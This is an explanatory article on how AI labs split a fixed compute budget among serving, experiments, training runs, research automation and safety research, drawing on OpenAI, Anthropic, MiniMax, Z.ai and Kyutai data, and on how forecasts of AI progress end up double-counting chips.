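# How AI labs divide a fixed compute budget, and what that implies for forecasts of AI progress

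## What does an AI lab spend its compute on, and why must the shares add up?

Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips used to build and run AI systems. An AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable models. It owns or rents a large but limited number of these chips, which it needs to test research ideas, train new models, answer customers' requests and, increasingly, run AI systems that do research themselves. The same chips can do all of this work. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and states that customers want more of it than the company has.

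An AI lab uses its chips for two basic kinds of work, training and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, by running data through the model and correcting its errors. Inference runs the trained model to produce output. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, according to *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Training takes more because it passes each token forward through the model, as inference does, and then passes an error signal back to correct the weights. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) points out that performance depends closely on training compute, but that a developer can also improve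 a finished model's performance by using more compute for inference, for instance by having the model reason through intermediate steps before it answers.

### Chips, chip-hours and operations

Analysts measure computing work in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 1e15 (one quadrillion) FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Labs own several generations and makes of chip, so forecasters convert them to H100-equivalents. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, gives Nvidia's later B200 a peak of 2.5e15 FLOP per second, so it counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

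That conversion suits training better than inference. Generating text one token at a time depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory, and by that measure Dean rates the B200 at only 2.2 H100s. He projects a purpose-built inference chip for 2027 that would equal 100 H100s by processing speed and 200 by memory speed.

No real workload reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Utilisation is the fraction of peak operations that a workload performs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower connections. It assumes much less for reinforcement learning, described below, but inconsistently gives 5 to 20 percent in the body and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. Dean uses 30 percent for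 a lab's whole budget and 10 percent for serving customers.

A stock of chips is a number at one moment. What a lab spends is the flow of chip-hours that the stock yields over a period, and the two connect as follows:

FLOP = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

In an example from Dean, a training run of 3e26 FLOP occupies 100,000 H100s for about four months. Multiplying the chip-hours by an hourly price gives the cost in dollars; Denain and Wu use $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

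### The uses, one by one

Before a lab commits months of capacity to a large training run, it runs experiments to find out whether a new architecture, data mix or training method helps. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into proposing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Some experiments fit on a few machines, but others have to be large because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. Epoch AI cites the need to test whether algorithms scale as one reason experiments take so much compute.

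The final training run produces the model that the lab releases. It starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text, and continues with post-training, which makes the model useful to people. Denain and Wu count both stages as the final run, but not the trials that prepared for it or any models that the lab trained and never released. They criticise the popular division of compute into "training" and "inference" because it hides that work.

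Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which is why utilisation is so low. Dean guessed in April 2025 that post-training would grow from 40 percent of a leading lab's training compute in 2024 to 95 percent by late 2027.

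Labs also use models to write training data. A model generates many candidate answers, and a grader keeps the good ones. Dean guesses that one such process uses sixteen tokens for each token it keeps. The chips are running inference, but the purpose is research and development.

Serving is inference for outside users, whether or not they pay. Research automation is inference for the lab itself, in which AI systems write code, launch experiments and read the results. Chan and colleagues note that many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel, as long as there is compute to run them.

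Safety research includes testing, alignment (the attempt to give a model the aims its developers had in mind) and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). The economist Gan (2026) lists all three in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Safety work consists of experiments and inference, like other research, so it can be counted separately or as part of a lab's research. Gan gives it its own share. Dean reports it as a fraction of the lab's internal work, with a separate line for monitoring, in which a model that uses little compute checks the output of models that use more. He calculates that a checker that uses a tenth as much compute per token and reads half the tokens adds one twentieth to the compute used by the models it checks.

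Finally, labs lose some chip-hours when machines wait between runs, jobs fail, or researchers stop to debug. Denain and Wu expect experiments to lose more time this way than final runs, because labs plan final runs to keep the hardware busy. Idle time is different from low utilisation, in which a chip is running a job but at, say, 30 percent of its peak. Published utilisation figures sometimes combine the two.

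Research and development compute is the collective name for everything here except serving and idle time.

### Compute conservation

Gan's model has three uses, customers, capability research and safety research, with shares *i*, *x* and *s* of a total *K*. The shares satisfy *i* + *x* + *s* = 1, none of them can be negative, and each use receives its share times *K*. A longer list of uses obeys the same rule:

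share(serving) + share(experiments) + … + share(idle) = 1

compute for a use = its share × total compute

The shares must add up to 100% if every chip-hour in the period is assigned to exactly one use. The hard part is drawing up a list that covers every use without overlap. Safety experiments, for instance, can count as safety or as experiments, but not both. If the total is fixed, any extra compute for one use must come from the others. The total is nearly fixed over a few months. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic, for example, buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more per unit for what it adds at short notice.

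### A worked ledger

Take an imaginary lab that runs 100,000 H100-equivalents for a year. That is small by current standards. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute in December 2025 at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and a separate Epoch AI analysis puts the world total at around 20 million. A year has 8,760 hours, or 31.5 million seconds, so the lab has 876 million chip-hours to spend. At 30 percent utilisation they yield

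100,000 × 1e15 × 0.30 × 31.5 million ≈ 9.5e26 FLOP.

At Denain and Wu's prices the same hours would cost between $1.3 billion and $2.6 billion.

The shares in the table are illustrative round numbers, not figures from an actual lab. In both of the last two columns, the share for research automation triples. The extra compute comes from serving alone in the first of these columns, and from every other working use in proportion to its size in the second.

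| Use | Share of chip-hours | Chip-hours (millions) | FLOP at 30% utilisation | Automation tripled, serving pays | Automation tripled, all pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | 35% | 307 | 3.3e26 | 25% | 31.1% |
| Experiments | 25% | 219 | 2.4e26 | 25% | 22.2% |
| Generated training data | 10% | 88 | 9.5e25 | 10% | 8.9% |
| Final runs: pre-training | 8% | 70 | 7.6e25 | 8% | 7.1% |
| Final runs: reinforcement learning and other post-training | 7% | 61 | 6.6e25 | 7% | 6.2% |
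| Research automation | 5% | 44 | 4.7e25 | 15% | 15% |
| Safety research | 5% | 44 | 4.7e25 | 5% | 4.4% |
| Idle time | 5% | 44 | 4.7e25 (lost) | 5% | 5% |
| Total (rows rounded) | 100% | 876 | 9.5e26 | 100% | 100% |

Tripling the compute for research automation would take 10 percentage points, or 88 million chip-hours, from the rest of the budget. Taking it all from serving would cut serving capacity by 29 percent, and taking it all from experiments would cut their compute by 40 percent. If all the other working uses were cut in proportion, each would lose a ninth of its compute, including safety research. Better scheduling could recover some idle time, but even eliminating idle time entirely would supply only half of the compute needed.

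The lab could use the 70 million chip-hours in the pre-training row by running 8,000 chips all year or the whole fleet for 29 days, provided the network between the chips is fast enough for one job to span them. The 3e26 FLOP run in Dean's example would take about a third of this lab's compute for the year.

Applying 30 percent utilization to every row is a simplification. If serving runs at 10 percent, as Dean supposes, its 35 percent of chip-hours yields only 1.1e26 FLOP, about 16 percent of the lab's operations. The shares add up to one whether they are measured in chip-hours or operations, but an activity's share can differ between the two. Its share of dollars can differ again if the lab pays different prices for different chips.

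### Shares of a growing total

Labs add chips quickly, so the compute for an activity can grow even if its share stays constant or shrinks. Dean's projection for a leading lab keeps training runs at 40 percent of compute from 2024 to 2026, while the lab's average stock rises from 250,000 to 4 million H100-equivalents. Training compute therefore grows from 100,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Serving falls from about a third of the projected lab's compute in 2024 to 13 percent in late 2027, but still grows from roughly 75,000 H100-equivalents to 2 million.

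Gan bases a policy on this arithmetic. In his scenario, compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. A lab that normally gives half its compute to capability research could wait a year and then follow the same research path with an eighth, because an eighth of the larger stock equals half of the smaller one. The shares still sum to one on every date, so the delay leaves seven-eighths of the lab's compute for other uses. Gan assumes that total compute grows at the same rate however the lab divides it, which is a strong assumption for a company that pays for chips partly with customer revenue.

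### What lasts after the chip-hours are gone

A chip-hour cannot be stored, so one that goes unused is lost, and one spent serving customers cannot also go to research. Much of what chip-hours produce, however, can be kept and reused. Model weights are a file, so a lab that has trained a model once can copy it onto as many machines as it likes without training it again, though running each copy takes more chip-hours. In their accounts, Denain and Wu therefore count the compute for a base model only once when a company released both the base model and a fine-tuned version of it.

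Generated data can likewise go into several training runs. A lab can use an experimental result in every later decision it bears on, and a more efficient algorithm reduces the chip-hours that each later job needs. Such results also spread to other labs. Denain and Wu observe that a competitor who learns what works can skip much of the costly exploration, sometimes just by knowing that something is possible.

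Gan likewise treats safety knowledge as a stock that research adds to and that protects every later model. In his illustrative setting, a month of safety research at the usual share cuts the monthly risk of catastrophe by 8.3 percent from then on. Nobody has measured this figure, so he fitted it to other people's judgments. He also allows for knowledge losing some of its value as models change.

A better algorithm changes what a lab can do with the compute it uses for experiments. The lab may divide its compute quite differently next year as a result, but this year's shares must still add up to 100%.

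### Why forecasters care

A forecast of AI progress usually combines estimates of how large the next training run will be, how many automated researchers a lab can run, how many experiments those researchers can carry out, and how much revenue will pay for the next round of chips. Each of these depends on compute, so a forecaster who estimates them separately can easily count the same chips twice. The mistake is hard to catch because labs rarely disclose how they divide their compute. Chan and colleagues want companies to start tracking this, and they list systems for classifying compute use among the things that still need to be built.

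Dean's forecast lists every use of the leading lab's compute in one table. For the last quarter of 2027, he assigns 35 percent to experiments, 22 percent to generating data, 20 percent to training runs and 6 percent to running automated researchers, which leaves 17 percent for customers and monitoring. He calls these shares a best guess, but they must total 100 percent, so running three times as many automated researchers on the same chips would take another 12 percent of the lab's compute from other uses.

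## How have labs divided their compute so far?

### OpenAI in 2024

Much of what outsiders know about a leading lab's budget comes from documents OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, which The Information and The New York Times described. OpenAI put its cloud computing costs for the year at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was writing off over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year write-off, which would put actual spending on research compute in 2024 at $2 billion. It added this to the training cost because it did not know how OpenAI distinguished training from research. That makes $5 billion for research and development and $1.8 billion for inference, or 74 and 26 percent of the total.

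The write-off period is a guess, but it has little effect on the research and development share, which drops to 69 percent if the $1 billion was the whole outlay and rises to 80 percent with a four-year write-off. A bigger problem is that the last quarter of 2024 was still a projection when OpenAI showed investors the figures. The $1.8 billion also presumably leaves out the inference Microsoft pays for itself when it runs OpenAI's models in products such as Copilot. The 26 percent is a share of OpenAI's own bill, so serving users probably took a larger share of all the compute that went into OpenAI's models.

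Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion paid for final training runs. It looked at models that OpenAI released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025, to allow for the delay between training a model and releasing it. The largest was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about that model's cluster than about its FLOP, so it multiplied the number of H100s (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and an hourly price of $1.50 to $3.00 per H100. Using the geometric mean of each range gives a cost of about $390 million. For other models, including GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo, it started from estimated FLOP.

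The final training runs together cost roughly $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion spent on research and development and 7 percent of all compute spending. The rest of the $5 billion went to experiments, generated data, unreleased models and other research. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the estimate, so an error about its training cluster would change the result substantially. If the number of chips, the duration and the price were all at the top of their ranges, the GPT-4.5 run would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

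### OpenAI in 2025

In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference, according to Epoch AI, which relied on reported figures. Research spending rose but its share of compute fell, so inference spending must have grown much faster. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites projections of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute that year. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple the 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, and half of that, more than $8 billion, would have gone to inference.

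GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. The change came from new post-training methods for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Researchers developed these methods around September 2024. Until then, most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less because post-training started from such a small base. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would once have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and no extra post-training.

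OpenAI could have used the same post-training methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time and the experiment compute. Each trial takes longer and uses more compute on a larger model, and good post-training data takes time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI's explanation is an inference from outside the company, but it fits the spending figures. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. The size of a flagship model's final training run is therefore a poor guide to how much compute its developer devotes to research.

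Epoch AI's researchers expected the dip to be temporary. They cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from a hundredth of pre-training compute to an equal amount in eight months, after which further increases would be expensive.

### Final runs at MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI in 2024 might have been unusual, so Denain and Wu made the same comparison for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research and development compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

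| Company | Spending period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies disclosed the spending, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They matched each spending period to the models released in a period starting one quarter later. For each model, they worked out how many chip-hours the training FLOP required and multiplied that by an hourly price.

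Suppose a model took 1e25 FLOP to train on H800 chips, which have a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second. At 25 percent utilisation, the run takes about 11 million chip-hours, which cost about $22 million at $2 an hour. The same run costs $12 million at 35 percent utilisation and $1.50 an hour, but $56 million, nearly five times as much, at 15 percent utilisation and $3.00 an hour.

Denain and Wu used a Monte Carlo simulation to carry this uncertainty through to the final percentages. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, each time drawing the inputs at random from their plausible ranges. Within each run, they applied the same utilisation and the same price to every model because they reasoned that both depend mostly on the market and the period. Separate draws for each model would have let high and low values cancel out, making the resulting range too narrow.

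MiniMax's percentage depends heavily on the cost of training its video model Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs make up 12.2 percent of MiniMax's research and development spending, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That figure is probably too low, because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Z.ai's percentage is probably too high, because its disclosed spending covers only compute services bought from other companies and omits hardware that it owns or leases.

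These figures are all shares of spending. Experiments tend to have lower utilisation than final runs, so final runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. For example, if final runs reached 30 percent utilisation and the rest of research and development reached 15 percent, final runs that took 10 percent of spending would account for 18 percent of the FLOP.

Denain and Wu also used the comparison to look for catch-up growth. If companies behind the frontier can skip experiments the leaders have already run, they should put more of their research budget into final runs. MiniMax's 22.6 percent fits this, as does Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models in a distillation campaign (distillation means training one model on another's output). But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's, as is MiniMax's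 if Hailuo is left out. With only three companies and such wide uncertainty about each, the comparison can't establish whether companies that are catching up spend more of their budget on final runs.

### The Moshi logs

Records of individual runs would avoid most of this guesswork. Kyutai, a French AI lab, provided such records for Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters that it developed over nine months. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 3,534 training runs. It measured each run in GPU-time, which is the run's duration multiplied by the number of chips (GPUs) it used. Every run used identical machines, so the figures are comparable.

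Designing the model and tuning its settings took 71 percent of the GPU time. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14 percent. Another 11 percent went to safety analyses and ablation studies, which test design choices by changing or removing parts of a system. Training the final models took less than 4 percent.

Most of the runs were small, but 13 percent of all runs used nearly 89 percent of the compute. A few hundred large jobs can therefore use most of a lab's experiment budget, and an outsider might easily mistake them for training runs.

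The percentages leave out the language model on which Kyutai built Moshi. Kyutai also trained that model from scratch, but supplied only its total compute and the compute for its final training run. The final run took about 15 percent of the total, compared with about 2.5 percent for the main speech model. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the difference to Moshi's novelty. Developers already knew how to build a language model, whereas Moshi was arguably the first model to take in speech and produce speech directly. This supports the idea behind the catch-up hypothesis, that known methods need less experimentation, although the evidence comes from a single project.

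López-Rauhut and her colleagues warn against applying Moshi's numbers to other projects. The logs also cover only training runs and the testing done during them, so they cannot show how a company divides its chips between research and serving customers.

### Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence of how a leading lab divides its compute now comes from Anthropic, which published its accounts in autumn 2026 as part of its application to sell shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the application as showing that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. At least 62 percent and 73 percent, respectively, therefore went to other uses.

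Gan's table of assumptions gives this as "at most 27–38%", which combines the upper limits for two different periods but is easy to misread as a range of uncertainty.

Press reports on the same accounts let readers check the arithmetic. Tom's Hardware gives the amounts for the first half of each year, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) has the same compute totals. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) puts compute and infrastructure spending for all of 2025 at $7.33 billion. The table's figures for the second half of 2025 are the full-year amounts minus the first-half amounts, with Anthropic's full-year spending on customers inferred from Gan's 38 percent.

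| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Serving paying customers | Customers' share, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $1.02 billion | 44% |
| Second half of 2025 | $5.0 billion | about $1.8 billion | about 35% |
| Full year 2025 | $7.33 billion | about $2.8 billion | 38% |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $2.38 billion | 27% |

The amounts for paying customers are Anthropic's "cost of revenue", an accounting term for what a company spends to deliver what it sells. The percentages are upper limits on the customers' share of compute, because they treat all of that cost as compute when some of it may have paid for other things.

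The 73 percent includes compute for people who use Claude for free, so it is not a research share. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million in the first half of 2026. Counting those users as customers leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, up from about 50 percent a year earlier. Some of that internal use may have nothing to do with research, so even 66 percent could overstate the research share. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute between training and research. Gan cites an Anthropic figure of about 6 percent for safety's share of research compute in a single week of 2026.

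The share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to serving paying customers fell even as its sales grew. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times its level a year earlier, while the cost of serving those customers rose only 2.3-fold and total compute spending 3.8-fold. Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 at the start of 2025. Demand exceeded its capacity throughout this period, so it could have sold more. The low share therefore reflects a decision to keep chips for other work, and is a poor measure of how much compute customers wanted.

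OpenAI and Anthropic may have been closer in research capacity than in total capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the capacity available to five developers, mostly from power use, spending and data-centre records. It converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds with 8-bit numbers. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic. Gan cites an estimate by Emberson and Edelman that about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development. If each company divided its chips in the same proportions as its spending, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and development, half its total, and Anthropic had about 710,000.

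The same calculation is not possible for the other three developers, because the estimates do not divide their capacity by use. The median estimates of total capacity are 1.58 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind, 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. Even the total is uncertain when a lab belongs to a larger company that needs chips for other products. For example, the 90 percent interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million.

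### Why the AI 2027 breakdown looks so different

Dean's table of compute use for the AI 2027 scenario includes a column for 2024, based on OpenAI. He guesses that 40 percent of compute went to training runs, 20 percent to generating data, 4 percent to experiments, 1 percent to research automation, 33 percent to serving and 2 percent to monitoring. He supports these figures with rough calculations. For research automation, he supposes that 1,000 employees each generated about 800,000 tokens a day. For serving, he starts from a public remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that its models were producing 100 billion words a day in February 2024.

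Much of the apparent conflict between Dean's figures and Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's spending disappears when both are put into the same categories. Dean puts experiments at 4 percent and training runs at 40 percent. Epoch AI's estimates put training runs at 7 percent and leave about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute budget for research and development other than final runs.

| Use at OpenAI, 2024 | Spending estimate, share of dollars | AI 2027 guess, share of chips |
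|---|---|---|
| Serving and monitoring | 26% | 35% |
| All research and development | 74% | 65% |
| of which final runs of released models | 7% | up to about 22% |
| of which everything else | 66% | at least about 43% |

The 22 percent comes from the two runs Dean describes to justify his 40 percent. One is a four-month pre-training run on 100,000 H100s, and the other is two and a half months of reinforcement learning on an average of 100,000 H100s. Spread over the year, they would use about 54,000 chips, or 22 percent of the 250,000 he thinks OpenAI had on average. He names no runs for the remaining 18 percentage points. If that compute went to trial runs and models that OpenAI never released, it belongs with exploration in the spending estimate.

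Reclassifying those 18 points reduces the gap over training runs from 33 points to 15, so a little more than half of it could come from how compute is categorized. The rest looks like real disagreement about the size of the runs. Dean's pre-training run takes 13 percent of the year's chips, while the midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 6 percent of the year's spending. His reinforcement learning takes another 8 percent. That is far more than Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's reasoning models, which it put at no more than 30 percent of the compute used for the GPT-4o models they were built on. Some of Dean's reinforcement learning may also have been experimental, in which case categorization explains more of the gap.

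The two accounts nearly agree on the broad split between R&D and serving, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both rely on press reports about OpenAI's costs in the same year. The number of chips has better support. Epoch AI used the electrical power OpenAI reported to estimate that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. The midpoint is about 245,000, very close to Dean's average.

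The choice of categories affects any forecast that starts from the 2024 column. Dean projects that the share for experiments will rise from 4 percent to 35 percent by late 2027. If large trial runs count as experiments, the starting share is much higher, and some of the projected increase would come only from the change in categories.

### Reporting compute by use

Labs could settle most of these questions by publishing how they divide their compute. Chan and colleagues propose the distribution of compute as one measure of AI research automation, and think companies could track it relatively easily. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with figures combined across the industry, because the information can be commercially sensitive. They also encourage independent organisations to make estimates from public sources, citing the estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending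 as an example.

Reported shares would be comparable only if companies defined their categories in the same way. In the Moshi logs, for instance, López-Rauhut and colleagues found that updating model weights took 90 percent of the GPU-time across all runs, and testing the models along the way took the rest. Final training took less than 4 percent of the total. A company could report either figure as its share for "training".

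## Where do estimates count the same compute twice?

Forecasts can count the same chips twice in several ways. Some make a lab's shares add up to more than 100 percent, while others inflate the total compute without changing the shares.

### Running copies on the whole fleet

In many forecasts of very rapid progress, a lab trains an AI system that can do research and then runs millions of copies of it on the same cluster. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that the lab would then have nowhere to train the next model. The forecasts depend on that next model, because they assume that the copies will help build a better AI researcher, which will in turn help build an even better one.

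In an invented forecast, a lab has 1 million H100-equivalents. The forecast's author assumes that each copy needs one H100-equivalent, so the lab can run a million copies. Those copies would use all of the lab's compute, but elsewhere in the forecast the lab also trains a successor, runs experiments and serves customers. The last two columns of the table show two ways to correct the total.

| Use | Chips in the forecast | Share | Copies get what is left | All uses shrink in proportion |
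|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the automated researcher | 1,000,000 | 100% | 10% | 52.6% |
| Training the successor | 300,000 | 30% | 30% | 15.8% |
| Experiments | 250,000 | 25% | 25% | 13.2% |
| Serving | 350,000 | 35% | 35% | 18.4% |
| Total | 1,900,000 | 190% | 100% | 100% |

The forecast is impossible because it allocates 190 percent of the lab's compute, but there is more than one way to correct it. If the lab leaves the other uses unchanged, it can run 100,000 copies, a tenth of the number forecast. If it cuts every use by the same proportion, it can run 526,000, but experiments lose almost half their compute. How much either correction slows research depends on how sensitive the pace of research is to the amount of compute for experiments.

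A lab can run copies of a model on its training cluster between training runs. If it trained for six months and ran copies for the other six, the cluster would average half as many copies over the year as it would running them full-time. The forecast counts compute twice only when it assigns the same chips to both jobs at the same time.

Inference Magazine guessed in early 2025 that labs use about 60 percent of their compute for serving, 30 percent for training the next model and 10 percent for experiments. It argued that running AI copies would displace experiments, so a lab should run none until the copies have better ideas than its best human researchers. The guess for serving looks too high for Anthropic, whose paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026. Copies would still take chips from other uses under any split, but the claim that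 those chips must come from experiments is weaker, because a lab could also serve fewer customers or train a smaller model.

Dean's table of uses doesn't count the same compute twice. Its shares add up to 100 percent in five of the seven periods it covers and to 99 percent in the other two, a difference that rounding could explain. He holds research automation at 6 percent throughout 2027 because a larger share would give the lab plenty of AI researchers but too little compute for their experiments.

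### Compute that a scenario adds for free

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024, the interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times as much thinking in total. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough additional compute to run the copies.

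The researchers estimated that AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how unsure they were. Most expected the time needed to run experiments to be the main constraint. One said experiments were already queued for compute.

The interviewers stated their assumption, so the scenario itself contains no counting error. A forecaster would count compute twice by applying the 2-to-20 range to a lab that has to run the copies on its existing chips. If the copies needed 20 percent of the lab's normal capacity, the scenario would describe a lab with 120 percent of the chips it has. If a real lab had been giving experiments 25 percent of its capacity and took the 20 points from that share, only a fifth of its experiment compute would be left. The interviewees had assumed that experiments would keep all of it.

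The scenario can still show how much extra labour would speed up progress if experiment compute stayed on its normal path. These researchers judged that 900 times as much thinking would make progress at most 20 times faster. That makes 20 a rough ceiling for a lab that runs the same copies on its own chips, since it would have less compute for everything else. However, the ceiling depends on compute staying on that path, and one researcher expected a company with that much AI labour to use some of it to earn money for more chips.

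The interviews also suggest that labour could make up for scarce compute in small experiments. The interviewees expected copies to speed these up the most, because small experiments usually take longer to code than to run. Copies could therefore be useful even if their ideas were no better than a good human researcher's, which is a reason to doubt Inference Magazine's conclusion that a lab should run no copies until their ideas are better than that. But small experiments can't replace all the large ones, because some methods work only at scale. The interviewees also disagreed about how much copies could gain by designing experiments better. The range comes from the informed guesses of just five people, all of whom Forethought found through its own professional networks. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

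### Inference inside training

A forecaster might estimate a lab's training compute from a list of its training runs, and its inference compute from the number of tokens its models generate. Both figures would then include the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that it used about 5.4e13 FLOP to search for each move and only 1e11 FLOP to train on it. Inference therefore made up more than 99 percent of the compute used to train the program. An analyst who counted the whole project as training, then counted the self-play again as inference, would nearly double the compute estimate.

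To comply with the European Union's AI Act, companies also need a rule for this work. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what developers should include. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and they allow a 30 percent margin of error in estimates. The table's last column shows which part of a lab's budget would normally include the same chip-hours if the lab did the work itself.

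| Activity | Counts towards the model's training compute? | Place in the lab's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's weights | Yes | Training run |
| Generating private training data, including samples the developer discards | Yes | Generated training data |
| Training earlier weights that the model reuses | Yes | The earlier training run |
| Generating data that is publicly accessible | No | Generated training data |
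| Evaluating the model | No | Experiments or safety research |
| Exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it | No | Experiments |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No | The parent model's training run |
| Training a reward model, which scores another model's answers | No | Post-training |

The compute total for a model includes some compute that a lab's budget lists separately, and omits much of the research behind the model. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, but has to count the compute for all 100. Suppose each sample takes one unit of compute to generate and three to train on, the usual ratio when the same size of model does both. Generation then takes 100 units and training takes 30, for a total of 130. A forecaster who enters the 130 as training and adds 100 for data generation counts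 the generation compute twice and gets 230 units.

Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower rule in a study for the Commission's research centre, which doesn't represent the Commission's position. They would count the compute used to generate data if the data depends on the current state of the model in training, as AlphaGo Zero's games did, but not if it could train other models equally well. The guidelines count the compute used to generate a private dataset even if it could train other models equally well, so two accurate "training compute" figures for the same model could differ.

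Definitions can shift within a single article. The split quoted earlier from Inference Magazine gives training 30 percent. A later passage gives it 20 percent and assigns 10 percent to "other things" such as generated data and safety research. Each version adds up to 100 percent, but a reader who combined the first version's 30 percent for training with the second's 10 percent for other things would reach a total of 110 percent.

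Automated researchers will make these categories harder to separate. One researcher in the Forethought interviews thought the best use of most AI workers would be to write training data for the next model. The same tokens could then count as research automation, data generation or part of training. A forecaster can record both the purpose of a chip-hour and whether it went to training or inference, but should use only one of these classifications to add up the total.

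### Several releases from one base model

Companies often build several models on the same base. OpenAI's early reasoning models, for instance, started from GPT-4o. Each model's training compute should include the compute used to train the base, because the model couldn't exist without it, but adding the models' totals together counts that compute several times.

If training a base model takes 9e24 FLOP and a company builds two models on it with another 2e24 FLOP each, each model has a total of 1.1e25 FLOP. Adding the two totals gives 2.2e25 FLOP, but the company used only 1.3e25, because the sum counts the base model's training twice.

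Denain and Wu avoid double counting in their spending estimates by counting a shared base model only once. They also leave out models that companies sold to customers without releasing them publicly. They think this probably makes little difference, because such models are likely to be lightly retrained versions of public ones.

The European Commission needs a different rule because it wants to know how much compute went into a single model. It therefore includes the training of any weights the model reuses. This is correct for a legal threshold, but adding up the totals for all of a company's models would overstate its budget. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

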